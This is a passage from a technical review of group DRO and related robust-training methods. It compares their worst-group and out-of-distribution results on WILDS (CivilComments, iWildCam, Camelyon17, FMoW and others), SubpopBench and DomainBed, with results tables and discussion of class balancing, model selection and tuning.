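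Koh and colleagues grouped rarer identities into the two broad categories, LGBTQ and other religions, so that every group has at least 500 test comments. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520, so its accuracy still has a standard error of about 2 points. For this reason, they ran every method five times instead of their usual three. Their model was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 40% fewer parameters. They tried four learning rates, left the other settings at standard values and used identity labels in the validation data to select models.

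### How much balancing explains

| Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Equal sampling | toxic or not | 89.8 (0.4) | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | toxic or not | 90.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Equal sampling | toxic or not × mentions Black or not | 89.2 (0.6) | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | toxic or not × mentions Black or not | 88.7 (0.5) | 65.6 (1.3) |
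| IRM | toxic or not × mentions Black or not | 88.8 (0.7) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | toxic or not × mentions Black or not | 89.9 (0.5) | 70.0 (2.0) |

The figures are test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets. The main WILDS comparison uses the four-group version of group DRO, which raised worst-group accuracy by 14.0 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3.

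CORAL and IRM gained about ten points, although neither minimises the worst group's loss. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features. IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, penalises features for which different domains would need different linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues built both on top of equal sampling from the four groups. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, but equal sampling raises their share to half. Equal sampling alone scored 66.2%, and adding the penalties lowered this by only 0.6 points for CORAL and raised it by only 0.1 for IRM. The hyperparameter search also selected the weakest penalty available for each method. Yang and colleagues, who describe no balanced sampling for IRM, later measured 63.2% for IRM and 63.7% for standard training on this task.

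Balancing the classes accounts for most of group DRO's gain too. Toxic comments make up 8% of the full collection of 1.8 million comments, according to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026). Standard training does better on the non-toxic majority, and its accuracy was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised the worst-group score by 13.2 points, without using identity labels in training. Group DRO with the same two classes as its groups scored 0.1 points lower than this balanced sampling.

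With four groups, group DRO beat equal sampling by 3.8 points. One possible reason is that it can reduce the weight on comments that mention Black people once their loss falls, whereas the sampling rate stays fixed. Chance may also have widened the lead, because the two methods were only 1.1 points apart on the validation set. Group DRO beat two-class sampling, the best balanced baseline, by 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs. However, two-class sampling is known to be the best baseline only from the test results. Four-group sampling had a slightly better validation score (66.6% against 65.9%), so anyone choosing between the two sampling methods on that basis would have picked the one that did worse on the test set. The adaptive weights therefore account for at most about four of the 14 points, and possibly none.

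Even with balanced classes, the errors follow a pattern. The next table shows the accuracy of two-class group DRO for each identity, ordered by how many of the test comments mentioning that identity are toxic.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 92.6 | 69.2 |
| Female | 14% | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4 | 72.0 |
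| Male | 15% | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| White | 28% | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| Black | 32% | 72.2 | 79.6 |

The model wrongly flags 7% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians and 28% of those that mention Black people. These differences can persist even when the losses on the toxic and non-toxic classes are equal, because low losses for some identities offset high losses for others within each class. Koh and colleagues tried the four-group version because accuracy was low on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. It helped slightly on the groups of comments that mention Black people but did worse on others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

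Neither version has a guarantee for all sixteen test groups. Toxic comments that mention Muslims, for example, are not a mixture of the four training groups. Koh and colleagues also trained group DRO on 512 groups, one for each combination of the label and the eight identities. Every test group is a mixture of these, so the guarantee applies to the expected losses, but this model performed about as well as the other group DRO models. With so many combinations, some groups must be tiny or empty, and a low training loss on a handful of comments is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones.

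Group DRO's 70.0% is still 22 points below the standard model's average accuracy of 92.2%, which Koh and colleagues use as the in-distribution reference. Part of the gap may come from comments that are harder to classify rather than from the shift, because annotators may disagree more about some identities. Koh and colleagues could not separate the two effects because some identities have too few comments to train a model on them alone.

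### Why the gain disappeared in SubpopBench

SubpopBench, a twelve-dataset suite by Yang and colleagues, includes the same task. In its main results, where no group labels are available, group DRO scored 61.5% on the worst group and standard training scored 63.2%. Group DRO scores higher than standard training when group labels are available.

| Group labels available in | Standard | Group DRO | Resampling | Reweighting | CVaR-DRO |
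|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 63.7 (1.1) | 70.6 (1.2) | 73.3 (0.5) | 72.5 (0.0) | 68.7 (1.3) |
| Validation only | 63.2 (1.2) | 69.5 (0.7) | 68.2 (0.7) | 69.9 (0.6) | 68.7 (1.3) |
| Neither | 63.2 (1.2) | 61.5 (1.8) | 61.0 (0.6) | 59.3 (1.1) | 62.9 (3.8) |

When the training set has no group labels, resampling and reweighting balance the two classes, and group DRO uses those classes as its groups. Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-group validation accuracy when only the validation set had group labels, and by worst-class validation accuracy when neither set did. When both sets had group labels, they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so those figures are the best each method could do.

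The SubpopBench setting closest to two-class group DRO in WILDS is the one with validation labels only. Group DRO scored almost the same in both, 69.1% in WILDS and 69.5% in SubpopBench. But its lead over standard training was 13.1 points in WILDS and 6.3 in SubpopBench, because the standard model scored 7.2 points higher in SubpopBench.

Much of that improvement probably comes from the network, since Yang and colleagues used BERT instead of DistilBERT. When they compared networks on this dataset, with group labels available, standard training scored 66.2% with BERT and 59.6% with DistilBERT. Their wider hyperparameter search may also have helped.

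The training data also differed. SubpopBench's test set has 71,854 rows, which equals the sum of the sixteen group sizes in WILDS. Each comment must therefore appear once for every identity it mentions, and comments that mention none must be absent. The worst-group scores are still comparable because the sixteen test groups are the same, but the average accuracies are not. About 18% of the test rows are toxic, compared with 8% of the full collection. If the training set has a similar make-up, class imbalance harms standard training less, so balancing has less to correct.

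The rest of group DRO's lead disappeared when the selection rule changed. Group DRO trained on the same two classes whether or not the validation data had group labels, but its score fell by 8.0 points when models were selected by worst-class accuracy, while the score of standard training did not fall. The published average accuracies and balanced accuracies (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) are enough to work out how accurately each selected model classifies toxic and non-toxic comments.

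| Selected model | Accuracy on toxic comments | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, either rule | 70 | 89 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO, best worst group | 77 | 84 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO, best worst class | 81 | 81 | 61.5 |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy favours a model that does equally well on toxic and harmless comments. Such a model flags more harmless comments, and the extra errors are probably most common among comments that mention Black or White people, which already had the most false alarms in WILDS. Standard training is weakest on toxic comments, so its worst group is probably toxic too, in which case selecting by worst-class accuracy and by worst-group accuracy favours the same model.

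All three models rank comments almost equally well. In each, a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one 89.8% or 89.9% of the time. On this task, two-class group DRO therefore seems mainly to lower the effective threshold for calling a comment toxic. Lowering a standard model's decision threshold might achieve much of the same gain.

Group DRO's 1.7-point deficit without group labels is within the variation between runs. The selection rule hurt fixed balancing just as much, lowering resampling by 7.2 points and reweighting by 10.6. A milder form of reweighting, based on the square roots of the class weights, still scored 68.6% without group labels at any stage, 5.4 points above standard training. When all methods had group labels in training, resampling beat group DRO by 2.7 points, so the adaptive weights again brought no advantage over balancing.

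CVaR-DRO scored 5.5 points higher than standard training when the validation data had group labels, but its probabilities were much less reliable. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 33%, compared with 8% for standard training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test on CivilComments, but in two versions, both of which use the WILDS split. Hill and colleagues explain that one version merges the eight identities into a single attribute and the other keeps them separate. Merging can hide low accuracy on individual identities. For instance, two-class group DRO in WILDS had an accuracy of 69% on toxic comments that mention Christians, but about 75% on average across toxic comments that mention any of the eight identities. Hill and colleagues use the merged version, as Idrissi and colleagues and Izmailov and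 colleagues did before them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, which includes group DRO among its baselines, counts the comments for each identity separately. Anyone who copies baselines from earlier papers, as Wang and colleagues did, therefore has to check which version each figure comes from.

When Hill and colleagues controlled for the amount of data and its group balance on the merged version, the worst-group accuracies of last-layer retraining and standard training had a correlation above 0.9. On CivilComments, group balance again seems to matter more than the training method.

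Surana compared standard training, reweighting and group DRO on a sample of 200,000 comments, again with DistilBERT. The groups combined the label with the first identity mentioned. Surana measured how well each model ranks comments and how reliable its probabilities are, rather than worst-group accuracy. The confidence intervals reflect the limited number of test comments but not variation between training runs, and some groups are small, such as the Jewish group with only 83 test comments.

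A fair model should rate a toxic comment that mentions no identity as more toxic than a harmless comment that mentions one. When the harmless comment mentioned Black people, the standard model did this 76% of the time, the reweighted model 82% and group DRO 84%. Group DRO did better than standard training for all eight identities, but reweighting did better than group DRO for all of them except Black. Both methods did worse than standard training at the reverse comparison, between toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless ones that mention none, wherever the sample was large enough to measure it.

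Better ranking did not equalize the error rates. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the standard model's error rate was 19.9 points higher on comments that mention White people than on comments that mention no identity. This gap was 20.5 points with group DRO and 21.7 with reweighting. For comments that mention Black people, group DRO reduced the gap from 16.7 to 14.7 points, while reweighting increased it to 22.8.

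Group DRO also made the model's probabilities less reliable. In Surana's test, calibration error over all comments was 1.3% with standard training, 4.2% with reweighting and 13.4% with group DRO. Yang and colleagues had found a smaller rise, from 7.8% to 12.3%, for group DRO with validation labels. Surana's standard model was less well calibrated on comments that mention the eight identities, with errors of 4% to 14%. With group DRO, the errors on these comments did not differ detectably from the error on other comments, but only because the model was poorly calibrated on all of them.

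Calibration matters when a platform lets the model decide only the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to human moderators. When Surana set aside the least confident 30% of predictions, the standard model's error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Group DRO's error rate on the remaining predictions rose as more of its least confident ones were set aside.

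## The nine WILDS datasets where group DRO did not help

Group DRO scored lower than standard training on all nine of the other WILDS datasets, which involve domains absent from training. Koh and colleagues included it for completeness, although its inventors had designed it only for subpopulation shifts. On the eight datasets scored in per cent, it scored between half a point and seven points lower. Some of these differences are much larger than the variation between runs, while others are well within it.

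| Dataset and task | Metric | Groups in training | Standard | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animals in photographs | Macro F1 | 243 cameras | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | −7.1 |
| RxRx1, genetic treatment of cells | Accuracy | 33 experimental batches | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | −6.9 |
| MolPCBA, activity of molecules | Average precision | 44,930 molecular scaffolds | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | −4.8 |
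| GlobalWheat, heads of wheat | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | 18 imaging sessions | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | −3.3 |
| Py150, code completion | Accuracy on class and method names | 5,477 code repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | −2.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue | Accuracy | 3 hospitals | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | −1.9 |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Accuracy in the worst region | Years | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | −1.5 |
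| Amazon, star ratings of reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 1,252 reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.5 |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellites | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 13 or 14 countries | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | −0.06 |

The scores are for the shifted test sets, with standard deviations in brackets. Average precision measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. The PovertyMap metric is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth.

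### Clear losses and differences within the noise

The standard deviations measure how much results vary between single runs, and a mean over n runs varies less. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between their means is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). On iWildCam, with three runs each, this is about 1.4 points, so the loss of 7.1 points is about five times as large. On RxRx1, MolPCBA and Py150, the loss is more than ten times the standard error. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but these four losses are too large for that imprecision to change the conclusion.

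GlobalWheat and PovertyMap are probably real losses too. The GlobalWheat difference is only about twice its standard error, but group DRO also lost 2.4 points on the validation images, where the standard deviations were only 0.4. Those images come from different continents than the training and test images. For PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues did one run on each of five divisions of the countries, so the standard deviations include differences in how hard each division is. This makes the comparison look noisier than it is. Group DRO also did worse on the overall correlation (0.75 against 0.78).

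The remaining three datasets are ties. Camelyon17 has ten runs per method, but its scores vary so much that the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, larger than the difference. On FMoW, the difference is less than twice its standard error. On Amazon, every test reviewer has 75 reviews, so a reviewer's accuracy can only change in steps of 1.33 points. Group DRO scored 53.3%, or 40 correct predictions out of 75, in all three runs. The mean and standard deviation for standard training fit two runs with 40 correct and one with 41, so the published difference is one review in one run. The gap in average accuracy over all reviews is clearer, with 70.0% for group DRO and 71.9% for standard training.

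### Small groups and unrepresentative groups

Group DRO needs a reliable estimate of each group's loss, and some of these groups are too small to give one. In MolPCBA, a scaffold is a cluster of molecules with similar structures. Training scaffolds contain 7.8 molecules on average, and each test scaffold contains only one. Only 1.4% of the labels are positive, so a scaffold's loss depends heavily on whether it contains an active molecule. Koh and colleagues attribute the poor results of group DRO, CORAL and IRM on this dataset mainly to underfitting, meaning that the models did not fit even the training data well. They report no training figure for group DRO, but average precision on the training data was 20.0% for CORAL and 15.9% for IRM, compared with 36.1% for standard training.

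RxRx1 has larger groups, but the hardest ones make up little of the test set. Its images show human cells after one of 1,139 genetic treatments (including no treatment), and its groups are batches of experiments run under similar conditions. Each batch uses one of four cell types. Sixteen of the 33 training batches use the most common type, on which models do well, and three use the rarest, on which they do worse. Group DRO would tend to give those three more weight, but only one of the fourteen test batches uses the rarest type, while seven use the most common. Koh and colleagues suggest that such differences between batches are a problem for any method that treats all batches alike. Group DRO also lost 7.8 points on new images from the training batches.

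On Py150, equal sampling, rather than the adaptive weights, could explain most of group DRO's lower score. The implementations of group DRO and CORAL both sample equally often from every repository, whatever its size. Both methods scored 65.9%, and their results on the validation sets and on familiar repositories never differ by more than 0.3 points. Testing this explanation would require training with equal sampling and no other change, which Koh and colleagues did not do on any of the nine datasets. They did balance the classes on iWildCam and Amazon, which lowered the scores by 4.8 and 1.8 points, respectively.

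### iWildCam and the new cameras

iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from motion-activated cameras that ecologists use to monitor wildlife. A model must assign each photograph to one of 182 classes, one of which is for empty pictures. The training set comes from 243 cameras, the validation set from 32 others and the test set from another 48. Lighting, vegetation, camera angle and the mix of animals all vary between cameras. The metric is macro F1. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

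Koh and colleagues treated each camera as a group and sampled the cameras equally often. Cameras in the whole collection have between 1 and 8,494 photographs, with a median of 194, and the average training camera has 534. Equal sampling therefore gives each photograph from a camera with 194 photographs almost three times the weight it has in standard training, and each photograph from a camera with 5,000 about a ninth of that weight.

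The adaptive weights then shift the emphasis further. With batches of 16 photographs, one pass through the training data takes about 8,100 steps, and each camera appears in roughly 520 of them. If one camera's loss stays 0.5 above another's for the whole pass, its weight grows to exp(0.01 × 520 × 0.5) ≈ 13 times the other's at the step size of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used. After several passes, a few cameras could have most of the weight.

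Giving a high-loss camera more weight may not help the model on other cameras. Some ecologists label every picture in a burst with the same animal, even after it has left the frame. A camera with many such pictures keeps a high loss whatever the model learns, so group DRO keeps raising its weight. Koh and colleagues also suspect that models on this dataset learn to associate particular species with particular places. Extra training on a high-loss camera may therefore teach the model more about that camera's background, which a new camera does not share.

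On new cameras, group DRO's average accuracy was 72.7%, slightly above the 71.6% of standard training, so its loss in macro F1 must come mostly from less common species. Group DRO trains for performance on the worst camera, not on the rare species that weigh heavily in macro F1. It also did worse on new photographs from the training cameras, with a macro F1 of 37.5 against 47.0. Its shift gap was smaller than that of standard training (13.6 points against 16.0), but only because its macro F1 fell further below that of standard training on the familiar cameras than on the new ones.

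Koh and colleagues made 25 comparisons across the nine datasets between standard training and group DRO, CORAL or IRM. Standard training did worse in only one of them, against CORAL on iWildCam, where CORAL scored 32.8.

### Camelyon17 and the new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to detect tumour tissue in the centre of each patch. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, the fourth supplies the validation set and the fifth the test set. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most different. Earlier research had found that slides from different hospitals differ mainly in staining.

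On Camelyon17, giving extra weight to the worst of the three training hospitals could not improve accuracy much, because standard training already classified 93.2% of held-out patches from those hospitals correctly. Group DRO classified 93.7% correctly. On the validation hospital, standard training scored 84.9% and group DRO scored 85.5%. Even if reweighting made the model equally accurate at all three training hospitals, the model would still not have seen the test hospital's stain.

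A small amount of data from the test hospital helped much more. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine, the accuracy of standard training rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This suggests that the test hospital's slides are not simply harder to classify.

Results on Camelyon17 vary so much between runs that training methods are difficult to compare. Over ten random seeds, with the same data and settings, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points for standard training and 7.3 for group DRO. Group DRO's average was 1.9 points lower, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could plausibly be anywhere from eight points worse to four points better. Validation accuracy varied much less and did not reliably identify the runs that would do well at the test hospital. For this reason, Koh and colleagues require ten seeds instead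 of three for Camelyon17 submissions to their leaderboard.

### FMoW, later years and the worst region

In FMoW, a model assigns satellite images to 62 types of building or land use. The 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2016 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions, all of which appear in training. (Wild-Time, a later benchmark, has its own version of this dataset for studying change over time.)

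Koh and colleagues used the years as groups, so group DRO optimized for the worst training year, although the test measures accuracy in the worst region. Group DRO was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate than standard training in all five regions.

Grouping by region might not have helped much either. The next table gives the standard model's accuracy on new locations, first for images from the training years and then for later images.

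| Region | 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |

In the training period, Africa was one of the two regions where the model did best. If the training losses followed the same pattern, group DRO with regional groups would have moved weight towards Europe and Asia and away from Africa, where accuracy later fell by 37 points. A method that sets weights from training losses alone cannot account for a later drop like this.

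A shortage of training images does not fully explain the collapse. Oceania also has few images, yet its accuracy in the later period was the highest of the five regions, even after falling 11 points. Koh and colleagues point to Africa's very different mix of land uses. Its images include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than those of other regions. When they replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, without enlarging the training set, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

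### How the protocol affects the comparison

In WILDS, the validation set has a shift similar to the test set's, but with different domains. Koh and colleagues stopped each run at the epoch with the best validation score and chose the hyperparameters by the same score. This score uses the same metric as the test, so on FMoW, for example, they selected by accuracy in the worst region.

Selecting models this way helps standard training a little, because it gives a method that ignores domains in training some indirect information about them. Koh and colleagues compared it with selecting standard-training models on held-out data from the training domains. The shifted validation set raised the test score by 4.5 points on Camelyon17 and by about one point on iWildCam and FMoW, and made no difference on PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150. Koh and colleagues did not report the same comparison for group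 DRO. The benefit is too small to explain why group DRO scored so much lower than standard training on iWildCam and Py150, and group DRO models were selected on the same validation set.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite in DomainBed, where validation data from the training domains led to better models than data from held-out domains did. One explanation, from Koh and colleagues, is that WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, whereas DomainBed datasets have a few that can be very different, such as cartoons and photographs. A model's performance on one new wildlife camera predicts its performance on another fairly well, but performance on cartoons may be a poor predictor of performance on photographs.

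The tuning favoured standard training more clearly. Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and regularisation for standard training and reused them for the other methods. On iWildCam, they tried nine combinations for standard training and one for group DRO. They tried three or four penalty strengths for CORAL and IRM but left group DRO's step size at its default. They also used no L2 penalty on iWildCam, FMoW and Py150. They relied on early stopping to keep the networks from fitting the training data completely. Since group DRO had needed strong regularisation on Waterbirds and CelebA, a separate search might have improved its results.

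The choice of datasets favoured alternatives to standard training, such as group DRO. WILDS includes only datasets on which standard training did much worse under the shift, so Koh and colleagues left out a driving dataset on which object recognition was barely worse in new places or weather. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York, where models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians. Training on the groups with the worst results did not help there, so the low accuracy was not due to the shift. Even with this selection, group DRO did not win on any of the nine datasets covered here. The selection rules also mean that the drops in performance under shift in WILDS are not typical of prediction problems in general.

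### DomainBed and the strength of a tuned baseline

A year earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion about new domains using DomainBed, their benchmark of seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the held-out one. They compared nine algorithms, including group DRO with each training domain as a group, and trained 45,900 networks. They concluded that carefully implemented standard training performs as well as the state of the art on every dataset.

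On four of the datasets, they also set their standard model against the best published result they knew of.

| Dataset | Domains | Best earlier result | Tuned standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Digits at six angles | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | Photographs and three kinds of artwork | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | Four styles of picture | 65.5 | 67.5 |

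The figures are average accuracies on the hidden domains, in per cent. Standard training beat specialised methods by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the training objective was not the only difference between them. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the larger ResNet-50 for every dataset except the digits. They also cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images at random, which can imitate some of the differences between domains. The comparison of the nine algorithms is fairer, because they all used the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts. The table shows that a better network and better data augmentation can raise accuracy by more than the gains reported for specialised methods over weaker baselines.

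### Was group DRO the wrong method for these tests?

In defence of group DRO, Koh and colleagues note that it was designed for subpopulation shift, that CORAL was originally a method for adapting to a known test domain, and that neither was built for unseen domains. This defence is fair as far as the theory goes, since group DRO's guarantee does not extend to hospitals outside the training data.

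The four datasets that combine both kinds of shift could have tested group DRO under conditions closer to those it was designed for, but in three of them the training groups differed from the groups used for scoring. Group DRO was trained on years in FMoW, countries in PovertyMap and repositories in Py150, while the scores were based on regions, urban and rural areas, and accuracy on class and method names, respectively. These three results therefore don't rule out a gain from training on groups that match the score.

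The result on Amazon is harder to attribute to new domains. The groups were individual reviewers, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues also tested the models on new reviews by people in the training set, and group DRO still scored 55.8%, below the 57.3% for standard training. However, group DRO targets the worst reviewer rather than the 10th percentile, and it had only about 200 training reviews per reviewer from which to set 1,252 separate weights.

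Whatever group DRO was designed for, people who train models often cannot tell in advance which kind of shift they will face. A hospital that buys a tumour detector, for example, needs it to work on the hospital's own slides, and the WILDS results give no reason to expect group DRO to help with that.

### Pretraining and Multi-Expert DRO

The networks in these experiments, such as ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DistilBERT, are small by the standards of 2026. Koh and colleagues expected better networks and more pretraining to affect results, so they planned a separate list for entries that used them. The main leaderboard is for methods that use the default networks and no outside data. Camelyon17 has two tracks, and the one for general-purpose methods requires networks trained from scratch. The WILDS website now offers unlabelled data for most of the datasets, in some cases from the test domains.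 A method could use such data to learn what a new hospital's slides look like, but group DRO in its usual form cannot, because it needs labels to compute a loss.

Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to make group DRO more useful on new domains. They argue that a single classifier is too restrictive when the best decision rule differs between domains. Their network has one shared set of features and a separate last layer, or expert, for each of the m training domains. Let Rᵢⱼ be the loss of expert i on data from domain j. The method solves

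min over θ of Σᵢ Rᵢᵢ(θ) + γ maxᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ(θ).

The first term keeps each expert good at its own domain. The second penalises the worst of the m² expert-domain pairings, and γ sets the balance between the terms. With three hospitals there are nine pairings, such as the first hospital's expert on the second hospital's slides. As in group DRO, the algorithm keeps a weight for each loss and gradually raises the weights of the larger ones. Since nobody knows which expert suits a new domain, the model averages all the experts' outputs.

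The extra pairings do not extend the guarantee to new domains. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the outputs, so the loss of the averaged output is at most the average of the experts' losses. If every expert has a loss of at most M on every training domain, the averaged model does too, and its expected loss is at most M on any mixture of those domains. Group DRO gives the same kind of bound. Jeong and colleagues prove that if every expert is optimal on its own domain and does equally well on every other training domain, the shared features predict the label in the same way in all training domains, but whether they do so in a new domain has to be tested empirically.

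Jeong and colleagues tested the method on three WILDS datasets.

| Dataset | Standard | Group DRO | Multi-Expert DRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, from scratch | 70.8 (7.2) | 68.4 (7.3) | – | – |
| Camelyon17, pretrained | 84.2 (2.1) | – | 87.8 (1.9) | 87.3 (2.4), HeckmanDG |
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 31.5 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.1), CORAL |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.49 (0.03) | 0.51 (0.04), HeckmanDG |

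HeckmanDG is meant to correct for how the training domains were selected. The metrics are the same as before.

On Camelyon17, Multi-Expert DRO beat standard training by 3.6 points when both used networks pretrained on ImageNet. That gap is well outside the noise if both averages come from ten runs. Multi-Expert DRO also scored 19.4 points higher than group DRO, but that comparison is unfair because group DRO's network was not pretrained, and pretraining alone raised standard training by 13.4 points.

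On iWildCam, the lead over standard training is half a point, which is within the noise. Jeong and colleagues also altered the training images at random, which may have helped. They lowered the step size for the weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 because this made training more stable. Koh and colleagues had kept group DRO at 0.01, so part of its seven-point loss may come from a step size too large for so many cameras.

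Jeong and colleagues took the WILDS baselines in this comparison from earlier work, including the group DRO scores, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021. The comparison therefore shows how much a pretrained network helps standard training on Camelyon17, but not whether group DRO would gain as much or catch up.

They ran group DRO themselves on Waterbirds and CelebA. The new method had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on both datasets, with 89.4% against 85.7% on CelebA and 86.3% against 84.1% on Waterbirds. But they chose γ based on its results on these two datasets and kept group DRO at its original settings. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% on Waterbirds with a tuned version of group DRO.

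Across eight datasets with subpopulation shifts, the average worst-group accuracy was 57.6% for standard training, 67.4% for group DRO, 68.7% for simple reweighting and 69.5% for Multi-Expert DRO. To test whether Multi-Expert DRO's extra last layers alone explained its gain, Jeong and colleagues gave group DRO the same number of last layers and averaged their outputs. This version scored 67.8%, so most of the improvement over group DRO came from the new objective. They did not repeat this test on the WILDS datasets, where the two methods also differ in pretraining and in the use of altered images.

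## SubpopBench, twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

WILDS has only one dataset with a pure subpopulation shift, too few to show when group DRO helps. Yang and colleagues gathered twelve datasets of images, text and medical records into SubpopBench and trained over 10,000 models on them with twenty algorithms. Without group labels, group DRO had an average worst-group accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for standard training. One chest X-ray dataset accounted for 60% of that gain. Sampling the classes equally often did almost as well as group DRO, at 64.3%.

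### Four kinds of shift and how to measure them

Yang and colleagues describe an input x as a combination of core features, which belong to the label, and an attribute a, which does not. In Waterbirds, the bird is the core and the background is the attribute. Bayes' rule splits the prediction into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be the same in training and testing. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the class is. Skewed training data can distort the last two.

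Suppose a Waterbirds photograph shows a landbird on water, and the bird's appearance favours "landbird" by 4 to 1. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so the background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. Landbirds are also about 3.3 times as common as waterbirds, which favours "landbird". The combined odds are 19 / (4 × 3.3) ≈ 1.4 to 1 for "waterbird", which is wrong. Without the background, the odds would be 13 to 1 for "landbird".

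A spurious correlation is a link between attribute and label that disappears in testing. Yang and colleagues measure it by the normalised mutual information, 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), where H(A) and H(Y) are the uncertainty about the attribute A and the label Y, and I(A;Y) is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The measure runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other).

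Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are much rarer in training than others, and class imbalance means the same for labels. Yang and colleagues measure both as the entropy divided by its largest possible value, which is 1 when all values are equally common and approaches 0 as one value dominates. For the last type, unseen attributes, they only check whether the test set contains groups that are absent from training. This case is closer to domain generalisation.

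| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Link between attribute and label | Attribute balance | Class balance | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Hospital | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | no |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes | Sex | < 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.45 | no |
| CheXpert | Healthy or ill, from chest X-rays | Race and sex | < 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.47 | no |
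| CelebA | Blond or not | Sex | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | no |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | no |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | no |
| MIMIC-CXR | Healthy or ill, from chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | no |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | Setting, such as grass or rock | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | yes |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | no |
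| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation word | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | no |
| ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | Background, unlabelled | – | – | 1.00 | yes |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | Subtype, unlabelled | – | – | 1.00 | yes |

Six of the twelve datasets combine several shifts. For example, Yang and colleagues built CXRMultisite so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of those without it come from another. Fewer than 2% of the patients have pneumonia, so the classes are also unbalanced. MultiNLI counts as a case of attribute imbalance under the benchmark's measures, although most researchers use it to study a spurious correlation.

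### Training and tuning

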